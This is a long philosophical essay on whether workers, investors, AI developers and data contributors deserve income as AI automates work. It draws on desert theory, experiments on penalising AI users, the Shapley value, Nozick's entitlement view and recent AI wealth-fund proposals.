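The most sweeping form of the objection goes too far, because if people had to deserve everything that made their actions possible, nobody could deserve anything, even thanks. A strong swimmer who rescues a child deserves the parents' gratitude, even though she did nothing to deserve her long arms. Robert Nozick made this kind of reply to Rawls.

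Mankiw replies with an example about kidneys, which PBS summarises. People who did not yet know how healthy they would be might well agree to force anyone with two good kidneys to give one to a patient who had none. Few would accept this in practice, since people have rights to their organs, and Mankiw asks why they don't also have a right to the fruits of their labour. The comparison may support a right to keep what one's talents earn, but since nobody deserves their kidneys, it does not show that anyone deserves those earnings.

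Miller and Mulligan concede part of Rawls's point by requiring equality of opportunity, though people with less talent would still earn less. The swimmer's case also differs from that of a highly paid worker, because parents can thank everyone who helped in the rescue without running out of gratitude, while higher pay for the talented leaves less for others. In addition to his point about luck, Rawls thought society could regard the variety of people's talents as a common asset, because different talents make one another more productive. A surgeon's steady hands are worth more when somebody else is good at anaesthetics. Understood this way, the objection about talent is a version of the objection about the house.

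### Unfair pay without desert

Napoletano thinks dignity explains better than desert why some wages are unjust, even in cases where desert may still seem necessary. For example, if a firm pays its female engineers less than the men for the same work, the obvious complaint is that the women deserve more.

He begins by noting that a wage is one side of an exchange. If a worker can deserve the money, it's unclear why the employer could not deserve the labour, or why a gardener could not deserve the seeds he buys, yet people rarely talk that way. On this view, an employer who knowingly overpays his staff also gets less labour than he deserves, but hardly anyone would call that unjust. And if a rich woman with several good offers picks one that pays less than her work is worth, nobody seems to have wronged her.

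Defenders can answer that workers contribute something, while a customer buying seeds does not. Napoletano doubts this because both sides usually gain from a trade, and because people also contribute to one another's lives outside the economy. If contribution earns a reward, then good parents and great friends might deserve to be wealthy. Mulligan is willing to accept that raising children could make a person deserve income. This position is consistent, and it would matter a lot in a society where machines had taken the jobs but people still raised children. It also means that wages are a poor guide to what people deserve.

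Napoletano replaces desert with Suzy Killmister's theory of dignity, which is based on a community's actual norms about what raises or lowers a person in other people's eyes. If a community sees a certain salary as part of being a real engineer, a firm that pays women less signals that they are not real engineers. This explains why underpaid workers often feel humiliated, and why the rich woman, whose standing is secure, has no complaint.

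But these norms vary, so the explanation is weakest where injustice is most entrenched. If everyone in a society, including women, saw nothing degrading in paying women less, it is unclear which norm the pay gap would violate. Most people would still call the gap unfair, and desert gives a simple reason. Napoletano makes a good case that people can criticise many unjust wages without mentioning desert, but he does not show that they always can.

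He also considers a world that no longer needs human labour to give everyone a good standard of living. Having a job might then have little to do with dignity, and hiring a friend over a better-qualified stranger might not be unjust. A defender of desert would have to say that hiring the friend is as unjust in that world as it is now.

### When the same work contributes less

Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour translating contracts. Then AI begins to produce nearly the same translations for a few cents, and no one will pay her more than $8 an hour. Does she now deserve less, even though her skill, her hours and the pages she produces have not changed?

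A consistent defender of the contribution account would say that the translator used to deserve $40 and now deserves $8, because pay should reflect how much she adds, and her clients would now lose very little if she stayed at home. This is no reflection on her character. People who delivered ice were in the same position once households had refrigerators. They had done nothing wrong, but a town that kept buying ice it didn't need would have been supporting them rather than rewarding them for their contribution.

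A critic replies that, in that case, her pay reflected scarcity all along. Her pages are as accurate and as useful to readers as ever, and the only change is that clients can more easily get such pages elsewhere. Sen made a related point when he wrote that an Indian barber may do as much as a British one but will certainly earn a great deal less.

Behrle thinks that pay's dependence on scarcity weakens the account less than its dependence on other people's work. Others make a skill scarce by not supplying it, and someone who has translated nothing can hardly claim credit for translations. So a worker with a rare skill is not obviously taking credit from anyone. This is a fair defence of the translator's old wage, but it doesn't explain why she should deserve less now that her skill is less scarce, since nothing about her has changed.

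The two sides use "contribution" in different senses: what a person produces, or the difference she makes given whatever else is available. If it means what she produces, the translator deserves as much as before, but then competitive wages do not show what people deserve, and Mankiw's argument fails. If it means the difference she makes, wages still match what people deserve, but a software company she has never heard of can cut what she deserves by four fifths overnight. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that desert depends on facts about the person.

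The usual definition of marginal product has another odd consequence. A worker's marginal product is the output her employer would lose if she left, assuming it hired nobody in her place but made the best use of its remaining staff and equipment. A translator's marginal product is therefore lower if the firm's own computers could take over her pages, but not if a hundred equally good translators outside the firm are looking for work. She is replaceable in both cases, and it's difficult to see why only the computers should affect what she deserves.

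Mankiw's argument from the freedom to leave might justify giving displaced workers more, because they could insist on at least what they would produce by trading with one another without AI. But they would need land and energy to produce it, and that need is also the weak point of Restrepo's proof about total wages.

### How much of the output is the supervisor's?

The translator might find work checking what the AI produces. Suppose the AI drafts 50 pages an hour, she checks them all, and clients pay $4 for an unchecked page and $5 for a checked one. The firm takes in $250 an hour, and her contribution, in the difference-making sense, is $50 of that. If a better model raises the price of an unchecked page to $4.90, her contribution falls to $5 an hour, even though she reads as many pages as carefully as before.

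Suppose a law forbids the sale of any page without a qualified person's signature. Without her, the firm could sell nothing, so her marginal product rises fiftyfold to the full $250, even though she is no better a reader than before. But without the AI there would be almost nothing to sign, so it adds nearly $250 too. The case is like that of the two people with the beam, and her actual pay will depend mainly on how many others have the qualification.

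The same difficulty arises with simpler machines. Nieswandt describes a robot that stitches a shoe in half the time a person needs, though people still add the final touches. In her example, a worker who made 20 pairs a shift by hand can finish 40 with a robot. If the robot broke down, the factory would lose 20 pairs, and if the worker went home, it would lose all 40. Nieswandt notes that one could think both the workers who use a new tool and whoever bought it deserve part of the gain. Under competition, the workers' share depends on whether workers or robots are in short supply.

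Supervising a machine may also give people less to be proud of. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this an achievement gap, and *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out and criticises their argument. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's part in causing it, the effort and commitment she put in, and how voluntarily she acted. Automation, they argue, tends to reduce all of these except voluntariness. The risk depends on whether workers direct a machine, maintain it or follow its instructions, like a warehouse worker who collects goods along a route that an algorithm has planned.

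Scripter accepts that such gaps can open but doubts that they must add up to an overall loss, because automation may also make new achievements possible. Philosophers cannot settle whether it creates more achievements than it destroys, because that is an empirical question. He thinks the warehouse worker has a real grievance, but that it is better described as a loss of autonomy.

People's achievements don't always match their contributions to output. The translator who signs pages because the law requires it makes a large difference to output but achieves very little. An amateur who spends two years translating a novel that AI could translate in a minute achieves something but adds almost nothing to output. Her friends can still admire the result. As Behrle points out, praise is not scarce, and praising one person leaves no less for anyone else. Because income is scarce, people might still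 deserve praise for their work after they no longer deserve much pay for it.

### Contribution in the three cases of automation

Under partial automation, most workers still add something that other people would miss, so the contribution account supports the weaker version of the claim that income should be earned, which is that a worker should end up with more than an able person who does not work. It doesn't support the exact wages that markets pay, and it is a poor defence of very large gaps between them. It also gives the translator no claim to compensation for her lost $32 an hour. If a government ought to help her, the reason must be something else, such as her need.

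Under near-full automation, a few people whose tasks AI could not yet do might contribute a great deal. The account would support high pay for them and give most other people no claim to income as workers. The blogger Matt Bruenig, in *Leftist desert theory*, worries that desert would leave unemployed, elderly and disabled people with almost no entitlements. That follows only if justice consists entirely of giving people what they deserve. A person who has not earned an income by contributing does not therefore deserve to be poor, and other principles may still entitle her to a share.

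Behrle argues that individual contributions, properly counted, leave much of today's output unaccounted for. He calls this surplus "manna from heaven" and thinks nobody can object on grounds of contribution if society divides it equally. A highly paid worker today can dispute the size of the surplus, but under full automation she could not, because production would not need her work. The owners of the machines might still claim the output, but they could not do so as workers.

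Some people would still contribute even then. A priest whose congregation would not accept a machine in his place could deserve what its members chose to give him. If Mulligan is right about parenting, anyone bringing up a child could also deserve pay.

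## Pay as a return for effort and hardship

The translator whose rate fell from $40 an hour to $8 could object that she works as hard as ever. A consistent defender of pay by contribution has to answer that this doesn't change what she deserves. Other defenders of desert would agree with her, because they think pay should depend on the effort people make or the hardship they bear, regardless of what the result sells for.

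### Trying hard and putting up with things

On the effort account, people deserve pay in proportion to how hard they try. On the compensation account, they deserve it in proportion to the burdens of working, such as long hours, danger, boredom and years of training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists Sadurski and Milne among defenders of the effort account, and Dick and Lamont among defenders of the compensation account.

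Hard work is usually unpleasant, so both accounts often favour the same people, such as roofers working in summer heat. But suppose a gardener loves her job and works hard all day in safety, while a watchman at a fireworks depot spends his shifts half asleep, at risk of being killed in an explosion. The gardener deserves more on the effort account, but the watchman deserves more on the compensation account because his job is more dangerous. His lack of effort doesn't reduce the compensation he deserves for that danger, though it may give his employer good reason to dismiss him.

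Defenders of effort see pay as a reward, like a prize for the most improved pupil, whereas compensation makes up for a loss. Joel Feinberg, whose work on desert most later writers build on, saw that extra pay for hazardous or unpleasant jobs is therefore an egalitarian measure, since it only brings those workers level with everyone else. If the watchman were paid the same as the gardener, he would be worse off overall.

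Strictly applied, the compensation account justifies much smaller differences in pay than most countries have. Suppose a dentist gives up $30,000 a year during six years of training. Ignoring interest, she loses $180,000, or $6,000 for each year of a 30-year career. If she earns $100,000 a year more than her receptionist, some other burden of dentistry has to justify the remaining $94,000. If the state had paid her a salary that replaced the lost income, her training would not justify even the $6,000.

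Many unpleasant jobs pay badly. A person with no savings may accept night shifts in a meat plant for barely more than a day job in a shop pays, so the lowest wage workers will accept is a poor measure of how much hardship a job involves. Effort is also hard to measure, because an employer can count hours but can't see how hard somebody is trying.

Napoletano's doubts about whether anyone can deserve a wage apply here too. Even if he is right, the watchman could deserve something other than wages for the danger, perhaps a public payment.

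### Whether people deserve credit for trying

John Rawls, who objected that nobody deserves their talents, argued in *A Theory of Justice* that the same is largely true of effort, because even the willingness to try depends on a fortunate family and social background. A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may grow up to work harder than one who learns early that nothing he does at school makes any difference. An employer who pays her more for that effort is partly rewarding her upbringing.

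The *Distributive Justice* entry says the philosophers Zaitchik and Sher clearly refuted the sweeping form of this objection, which would leave nobody deserving even thanks. Wu, in a University of Reading thesis, replies more specifically that people deserve income for the effort they make, not for their ability to make it. Two people may have the same capacity for hard work while only one uses it.

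This reply shows that someone can deserve credit for trying, but not that the pianist deserves more than a man who tries less because his efforts were never rewarded. A fairer employer would compare each of them with others from a similar background, or ask how hard the effort was for each person. Nobody knows how to do this for a whole workforce, and it would have odd results. If work comes so easily to the pianist that ten hours a day hardly tires her, she might deserve less than someone who struggles through six.

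Rawls's objection does little to weaken the compensation account. The objection relies on the idea that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving, and compensation is the standard counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman in which a restaurant serves spoiled food and its customers fall ill. They deserve compensation, although they were not responsible for falling ill. Similarly, if a man works in a mine because his village offers no other work, his bad luck strengthens his claim to compensation.

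The compensation account has more trouble with burdens that people choose. A mountaineer spends weeks in cold and danger, but few people think the public should pay him for it. Miners, unlike mountaineers, supply something other people want. So although the account does not base pay on output, it still has to require that the work be of some use to others.

### When fewer jobs are a burden

Under partial automation, the translator has a better case on both accounts than she had on the contribution account. If she translates the same pages by hand for $8 an hour, her effort and hours have not changed, so she deserves the same pay as before. If she moves to checking 50 machine-written pages an hour, she may well find it duller than translating. If so, the compensation account supports paying her more, even if a better model has made her checks nearly worthless to the firm.

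She may also have a claim for her training. Suppose it cost her $120,000 in lost earnings, which she expected to recover at $4,000 a year over 30 years, and AI takes over the work after ten. She has recovered $40,000 and is still $80,000 short. A critic could reply that she took a risk when she chose her profession. But if society wanted translators and encouraged her to become one, it should arguably bear part of the loss. This argument supports helping the generation that automation displaces, but not people who grow up later and never train for such a job.

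Near-full automation would leave some unpleasant work, and the compensation account supports paying well for it. Imagine a city where most people live on a public payment of $30,000 a year, but which still needs 40 people to clear sewers that robots can't reach. Those workers would deserve more than $30,000, and the extra should shrink if better equipment made the job safer. (A rota would spread the burden among residents instead of paying a few people to bear it.)

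The public payment would also make the burden easier to estimate. Nobody would take the job out of desperation, so the city would have to raise its offer until 40 people agreed. If that took an extra $15,000, the sum would roughly compensate the most reluctant of the 40. The others mind the work less and would have accepted less, so part of their extra pay is a job rent, which they do not deserve as compensation.

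However, much of the remaining work might be pleasant. A footballer could still earn a fortune because crowds want to watch him and few people play as well. If he loves the game and risks no injury, he has no claim to extra pay under the compensation account, though the effort account supports some reward if he trains hard. If jobs became so scarce that people wanted one for its own sake, having a job would be an advantage, and workers would need no compensation for doing theirs.

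Under full automation, production imposes no burden on anyone, so nobody has a claim to extra income for bearing one. The compensation account would then permit equal incomes but not require them, because it concerns only the differences that work can justify. The *Distributive Justice* entry notes that modern desert principles usually apply to working adults and leave basic needs to other principles. Anyone who favors equal incomes would still have to explain why equality is the right starting point and why owners of machines should not have more.

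### Effort that produces nothing

Effort differs from burden in this respect because people can keep trying after their work has become useless. A defender of the effort account has to decide whether they would still deserve an income for trying.

Most would probably refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the goal usually has to seem worthwhile, and that philosophers rarely treat "quixotic effort" as a basis for desert. Some failed efforts may still qualify. A search party that spends a night on a mountain looking for a lost child deserves thanks even if the child was asleep at a friend's house. The searchers had good reason to think they might help, while a man who digs a hole and fills it in knows from the start that he won't help anyone.

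Automation would make much more of people's effort as pointless as the effort spent on the hole. Today a worker who tries hard can usually expect to produce something that others would otherwise lack. Once a machine can produce as much of it as anyone wants, she knows in advance that her effort will add nothing. The effort account would then either support paying people for work everyone knows is pointless, or give almost nobody a claim to an income.

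According to the *Distributive Justice* entry, the concept of desert does not itself require effort to be economically productive; societies add that condition because they want higher living standards. If living standards no longer depended on anyone's work, a society could still reward effort at other things it valued, such as caring for a neighbour or learning an instrument. But a government that paid people this way would need a list of approved pursuits and a way to check that people were trying. It would also have to explain why someone who tries hard at the violin should have more money than someone who goes fishing, when the money has no connection with what either of them does and admiration seems enough of a reward for the violinist.

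### What people reward in experiments

Many people seem to value effort even when it produces nothing extra. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 participants, covering paid work, personal fitness and charity fundraising. In one experiment, which team member Azim Shariff describes in *Does Working Hard Really Make You a Good Person?*, participants read about two people who make the same number of widgets, of the same quality, in the same time, but one finds it much harder. Participants thought the struggling worker less competent but more moral, and preferred that worker as a partner. The team found the same pattern in South Korea and France, and Roth's *Is it Worth the Hustle?* replicated one of the eight studies in Germany and Mexico.

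Another experiment describes a situation very close to the automated economy. Participants read about Jeff, a medical scribe with three years left on a guaranteed contract. New software can do his job just as well for free. His employer lets him either stay at home on full pay or come in, for the same pay, to do work that the software could do. Half the participants read that he went home, and half that he kept working. Those who read that he kept working rated him less competent, but warmer and more moral.

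Shariff explains this as a way of choosing partners. A person who puts effort even into a meaningless task will probably also help when it matters, so people treat hard work as a sign of good character. That is a sensible reason to want Jeff as a friend or colleague, but a weaker reason to pay him more than a scribe who went home, since effort on a meaningless task is a useful sign only because effort on other tasks does some good. Shariff thinks the habit causes harm when a whole society adopts it, and a Research2Reality article on his talk links it to resistance to universal basic income.

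Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, asked participants how much workers should be paid for a job done with or without AI. Across 11 studies with 3,846 participants, people consistently gave less to workers who used AI, including when they set real bonuses. They thought these workers deserved less credit.

The expanded version of the paper, *The AI Penalty* (2026), reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants. It attributes the cuts to perceptions that AI users try less and that they have less "agency", meaning that the central ideas in the work are not theirs. Workers who did the creative core of a task themselves recovered most of the lost pay. Contracts that forbade pay cuts also reduced the penalty. The finding about agency suggests participants were partly judging who had made the product. If so, their judgements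 support the contribution account as well as the effort account.

In a British experiment, people gave up their own money to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people count small pictures in five crowded grids, for a bonus of 20p per correct answer. Some could press a button to see an AI's answer. The researchers then gave 491 other people 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of workers who had got all five right, with each penny spent destroying five pence.

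On average, participants destroyed about 10% of a worker's bonus if the worker could have used AI but did not, 14% if the worker had used it once, 25% if three times and 36% if all five times. Nobody gained from the destruction, and every worker had given the same correct answers. But destroying 36% of a £1 bonus cost the participant only about 7p, and half the participants destroyed 20% or less even when the worker had relied on AI throughout. The task was also counting pictures, which leaves the worker nothing to add once the AI has answered, so people might judge AI-assisted writing or design differently.

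Participants remained somewhat suspicious of workers who said they had not used AI. They destroyed 11.5% of these workers' bonuses, compared with 9.7% when they could see that a worker had used none. When workers admitted relying on AI entirely, participants destroyed slightly less than when they saw this for themselves.

In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers whose own reliance on AI had been open to an evaluator's judgement still marked down others who had relied more on it. They scored 20 profiles showing other workers' accuracy and AI use in an earlier job. But they were paid for predicting how many answers each worker would get right in the next job, so a low score may reflect a guess about skill rather than a belief about what the worker deserved.

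### What popular belief can show

In these experiments, many people valued effort even when output was the same, and some paid to act on that judgement. A theory of desert that dismissed this completely would need a good explanation, because philosophers also test their theories against ordinary judgements about cases. A government that pays people who do not work should also expect some voters to resent it, even if those people cost nobody anything.

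But a belief can be common because it was useful in the past. When hard work usually produces something people need, admiring it helps them choose reliable partners without examining what each hour produces. That habit would persist for a while even if hard work stopped meeting anyone's needs, and the participants would probably still have admired Jeff. Their admiration is therefore poor evidence that he deserves an income for typing notes that no one needs.

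Some of the penalty may also express hostility to AI itself. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises research in which most surveyed Americans who opposed AI said they would still oppose it even if it proved safe and beneficial. That doesn't make them wrong, since opponents of torture would say the same about torture. But it means a pay cut for using AI can't be read simply as a judgement about effort.

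Attitudes may change as more people use these tools. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, participants who regularly used AI increased their punishment less steeply as a worker relied on it more. People with a more favourable attitude to technology in general did not show this pattern. The regular users may already have been more tolerant, so only a study that followed the same people over time could show whether using AI makes them care less about effort.

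## Who deserves the income that AI produces

The translator in the earlier examples lost $32 an hour when AI took over most of her work. Her clients keep much of that money because they pay less for translations. The rest goes to the company that runs the AI, and through it to shareholders, engineers and the firms that supply chips and electricity. Even if the translator no longer deserves $40 an hour, it doesn't follow that these people deserve the difference. Their claims have to meet the same standards of contribution, effort and burden that applied to hers.

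### Investors

Investors usually base their claim on saving or on risk. Suppose a nurse goes without holidays for five years and puts the $10,000 she saves into shares of an AI company. She gave something up, and her money helped build a data centre that other people use, so the compensation account supports some return. Her neighbour inherits $10,000 and buys the same shares. He also gave up the chance to spend the money, but that is a smaller sacrifice than five years without holidays. A billionaire who keeps his fortune in the same company because there is nothing more he wants to buy gives up almost nothing. All three receive the same dividend per share, even though their sacrifices differ.

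Behrle's restriction requires a fact about the person, and the usefulness of a data centre is mainly a fact about the data centre. It therefore does not seem enough for a defender of the contribution account to answer that sacrifice doesn't matter, because the billionaire's money built more data centres than the nurse's. Someone who backs a company with a good idea after everybody else has rejected it does contribute judgement. A person who owns the same company through an index fund, which automatically buys shares in every large firm, has not made that judgement.

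Investors have a better argument when they say they deserve a reward for bearing risk, but it justifies less money than the winners receive. Imagine ten people who each put $100 into a different AI start-up. Nine companies fail and the tenth pays its investor $2,000. Together the ten people have turned $1,000 into $2,000, so if bearing risk deserves a reward, each has a claim to about $200. The winner took the same risk as the other nine, so the remaining $1,800 rewards her for picking the right company. She may deserve part of that if she picked it by skill. If she guessed, she deserves no more than the others, although she may still have a right to keep what she won.

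However much of AI's income investors deserve, most people would receive little of it because ownership is so concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for US public share ownership, and ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, says the richest 10% own 93% of all equities.

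### Developers

The people who build AI have a more direct claim, since someone had to invent the technology. Past inventors may even have been underpaid. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business kept only about 2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, a company whose software saves its users $100 keeps about $2, and a founder's enormous fortune could still be a small fraction of the value they contributed.

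How much an AI developer contributes depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a translation system saves its users $12 billion a year, and a rival would have released an equally good one three months later. Measured by the difference it made, the first developer contributed three months of savings, or $3 billion. If it keeps 2% of the savings, it earns $240 million a year, so after twelve and a half years it has received as much as it contributed. Several companies are now building similar models, which makes it hard to argue that any one of them is responsible for most of what AI will do.

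Nordhaus's figure is also an average for a whole economy over half a century, and AI companies could keep a much larger share. Growiec and colleagues expect a few firms to dominate, because training a leading model is very expensive while copying it onto more computers is easy. They think income from AI software may rise sharply for a time and then shrink as a share of the total, as chips and robots become the scarce resource. Most of the income would then go to others, even though developers may have the strongest claim to it of anyone in the industry.

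### People whose work trained the models

An AI model learns to write from text that people wrote. In an article published by his Senate office, Senator Sanders says AI companies have "essentially" stolen the creative work of millions of people. He quotes Altman's description of the training material as our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". If the translator's old translations were on the internet, they may have helped train the system that replaced her.

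*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, makes an economic case for paying people for the data they produce. It argues that technology companies treat data as a kind of capital that users leave behind and firms are free to collect, and it proposes treating data at least partly as labour. Some income from AI would then be earned income, and people whose jobs had disappeared might find paid work supplying and improving data.

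It is hard to say how much each person should get. Suppose a model needs the work of 999 writers, and 1,000 have supplied it. Any one of them could withdraw without making the model worse, so each has a marginal product of zero. If two withdrew, there would be no model. A company that paid each writer her marginal product would therefore pay nothing for work it needs. This is the attribution problem again, and it suggests why the article's proposals included unions of data workers. A union could withhold enough work to prevent the model from being built, which no single writer could do.

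Neither effort nor burden gives the writers a much clearer claim to the income from AI trained on their work. They worked hard on their books and articles, but for other purposes, and training a model on a novel requires no extra work from the novelist. Her strongest complaint is that the company used her work without asking. That complaint is about her rights, and it would be just as strong if the book had taken her little effort.

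### A formula for dividing a joint product

The Shapley value, the averaging method Mulligan used, is one way to turn such overlapping claims into shares. For example, a data holder and a developer might be able to make a model worth 100 together but nothing of value alone. Whoever joins first adds nothing, and whoever joins second adds 100. Each joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each one's share is (0 + 100) / 2, or 50.

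This result depends heavily on how one describes the situation, even though it looks like a finding about who contributed what. If the developer could make a model worth 40 from books that are out of copyright, he adds 40 when he comes first and 100 when he comes second, so his share rises to 70 and the data holder's falls to 30.

The shares change even more if 1,000 separate writers replace the single data holder. The developer adds 100 if enough writers have joined before him, and nothing otherwise. He is equally likely to arrive after 0 writers, after 1, and so on up to 1,000, so he has 1,001 possible positions. If the model needs 999 writers, only two positions are late enough, and he gets 100 × 2/1,001, or about 0.2. If any 100 writers are enough, 901 positions are late enough, and he gets about 90.

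| Who takes part | Developer | All writers together | Each writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer and one union of 1,000 writers | 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| The developer and 1,000 separate writers, any 999 of whom are enough | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 |
| The developer and 1,000 separate writers, any 100 of whom are enough | 90 | 10 | 0.01 |

Forming a union would cut the writers' share by half in one case and multiply it by five in the other, even though nobody would have written or programmed anything different. It's hard to believe that what they deserve would change in the same way. Someone also has to decide who else counts as a participant. If an electricity company is indispensable too, each of the three parties in the first case gets a third. The shares also don't depend on how participants obtained what they contributed, so a thief who supplied stolen data would get the same 50 as its rightful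 owner.

The Shapley value is still useful for bargaining, for example when a publisher and a developer agree on who the participants are and want a rule that treats them alike. But it can't settle a dispute about who deserves what, because the parties would have to agree on most of the answer before they could calculate it.

### Knowledge from past generations

A complete list of contributors to AI would include people who have died, because developers rely on calculus, electrical engineering and thousands of years of written language that they did not produce. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, applied this point to all modern income. In *A Basic Income for All*, he compared average incomes in rich and poor countries. He thought the main cause of the difference was social capital, and that laziness explained little of it. By social capital he meant mostly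 stored knowledge, including the know-how to run organisations and governments. He guessed that it produces at least 90% of income in places like the United States and north-western Europe.

Simon wrote that one could therefore argue on moral grounds for a flat income tax of 90%, which would return that wealth to its real owners, all members of society. He then discussed a rate of 70%. By his figures, half of the revenue would pay for all government programmes, and the other half would give every US inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Taxpayers would keep 30% of their income, which he called generous because it was three times what he thought they had earned.

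*Unjust Deserts* (2008), by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly, argues that today's rich are taking a common inheritance, since most of what they receive comes from knowledge that no living person created. The book draws on research by Robert Solow, who in 1957 attributed about seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technical change and the rest to additional capital.

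The attribution problem applies to Simon's 90% if the figure is used to measure contribution. A bus driver in Stockholm may earn ten times as much as one in a poor country, which shows that she owes a great deal to the society around her. But it doesn't show that Swedish society contributes nine tenths of the bus service, because the bus wouldn't run at all without a driver. Solow's figure is also less helpful than it looks. He calculated technical change as the growth left over after counting labour and capital, and some of that growth came from salaried engineers working at the time.

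These objections don't defeat the negative half of the argument. Nobody living deserves credit for inventing calculus, so neither developers nor anyone else alive can claim to deserve the part of AI's output that depends on it. In Behrle's story of the house, the builders had a claim on the harvest because they had built the house. The people who built up our knowledge are mostly dead, and being born after them isn't an achievement. An equal division may be the fairest way to share something that nobody deserves, but defending that claim requires a further principle about equality.

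Someone could also object that knowledge, unlike land, is not used up. An AI company founder who relies on calculus leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and anyone could have used it as he did. Simon answered that access is unequal in practice, because families and other privileged circles pass on knowledge and connections to their own members. His answer is stronger for AI, because training a leading model on humanity's writing takes billions of dollars' worth of computers, which most people cannot afford.

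### Owning without deserving

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a way to defend the owners of AI without claiming that they deserve their income. Nozick argued that a person is entitled to a holding if she acquired it justly. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, sets out Nozick's three principles. People may take or create unowned things without violating anyone's rights, they may receive things through voluntary exchange or gift, and anyone who suffers a violation of these rules is owed compensation.

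Nye illustrates the entitlement view with an example. Mary works hard to gather coconuts and gives many to her partner, Martin. Kevin, whose own partner gathered none, then takes half of Martin's. Martin did nothing to deserve the coconuts, yet Kevin seems to wrong him. The heir of an AI founder could say the same about her shares. The entitlement view has the advantage of explaining why people may keep gifts and winnings, but it makes owners' claims depend on how they acquired what they have. If companies violated authors' rights when they collected training data, the principle of compensation requires them to pay those authors, not citizens in general.

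Nozick also adopted a condition from John Locke, now known as the Lockean proviso. A person may take unowned things for herself only if this leaves others no worse off than they would be if she had not. For instance, someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge thirsty travellers whatever he likes. An owner can satisfy the condition by compensating anyone the ownership would otherwise leave worse off.

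This condition doesn't cover displaced workers' most obvious complaint, because Nozick excluded losses caused by competition. If I take materials nobody owns, use them to make what you already sell and win your customers, he doesn't count your loss. The translator's lost $32 an hour is a loss of this kind. Nozick also compares people's situation with what it would be if resources had been left unowned, so her old salary is irrelevant. Nye reports that the average real wage in the US was $23.68 an hour at its peak in 1973 and $22.65 in 2018, and blames automation for much of the stagnation. Even if he is right, American workers in 2018 were far better off than people would be in a world without private property.

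Near-full automation could change that. Data centres and robots need land, energy and minerals. If their owners bought up so much of these that people without wages could neither afford food nor find land on which to grow it, those people would be in the position of the travellers at the water hole. The owners would then owe them compensation on Nozick's own terms. It might not be much, because it would only have to bring people up to what they could have had if nobody owned the resources. The proviso therefore supports a minimum income in a rich automated economy, but not a share in its growth. (Philosophers who think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources would set the minimum higher.)

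Nye criticises the entitlement view more directly. Nozick accepted taxes to pay for police and courts, so property rights can't be absolute, and Nye sees no principled reason to allow only those taxes. He borrows a case in which the only way to save a drowning woman is to take an absent billionaire's yacht, and the rescuer knows this will do a million dollars' worth of damage. Most people would take the yacht. Nye concludes that light coercion is permissible when it prevents enormous harm at relatively trivial cost to the person coerced. If the owners of AI received most of a much larger national income, a tax that kept everyone else housed and fed would easily meet that description. This seems the most secure argument for taxing them, because it works even if they deserve all of their income.

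### Public funds, capital shares and compute

These claims favour different recipients. Payment for training data would go to authors in any country, roughly in proportion to how much they supplied. An equal division of inherited knowledge would include everybody, and Nozick's proviso would compensate only people whom ownership had left worse off. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 use one of these claims to justify a payment that fits another.

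*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Sanders's office, bases the public's claim on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what millions of writers, artists and others have made. Yet the bill's direct payments would go only to Americans. A Nigerian journalist whose articles helped train a model would get nothing, while an American novelist would get the same as an American who had never written anything. Equal payments make sense if the claim rests on inherited knowledge, but then it is hard to justify excluding people in other countries. The bill could be defended more modestly, without the appeal to humanity, as a tax on companies under American law for the benefit of American residents.

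According to the office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would make a one-time transfer of half their shares to the fund. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and pay out 5% of the fund's value each year. The public would not have paid for the shares, but it would still be exposed to losses, although the summary says the companies would bear them and not the government. If a company failed, a fund that owned half of it would bear half the loss, and the payments would shrink. The fund might also have to sell shares to make the payments, since AI companies are short of cash and may pay no dividends. Selling 5% of its holdings each year would reduce the public's half to about 30% within ten years.

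Supporters of public ownership often point to Alaska, which has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. The dividend reached more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 this year, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Oil suits the argument because nobody made it. AI is a mixed case because living people built the models out of material they had inherited. The comparison therefore supports public ownership of part of AI's value, but doesn't show that the public should own half. Schena reports a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans favoured transferring half the companies' stock.

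OpenAI's proposed public fund would invest more widely, in AI companies and in the firms that adopt AI. This fits the argument from inherited knowledge better than Sanders's bill, because a bank or a drug company relies on past discoveries as much as a software firm does. The plan, as Gardels quotes it, leaves open where the money would come from. Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If they issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 5% of each company after two years, the size of the stake that Moon reported in July. It would own half after about 28 years.

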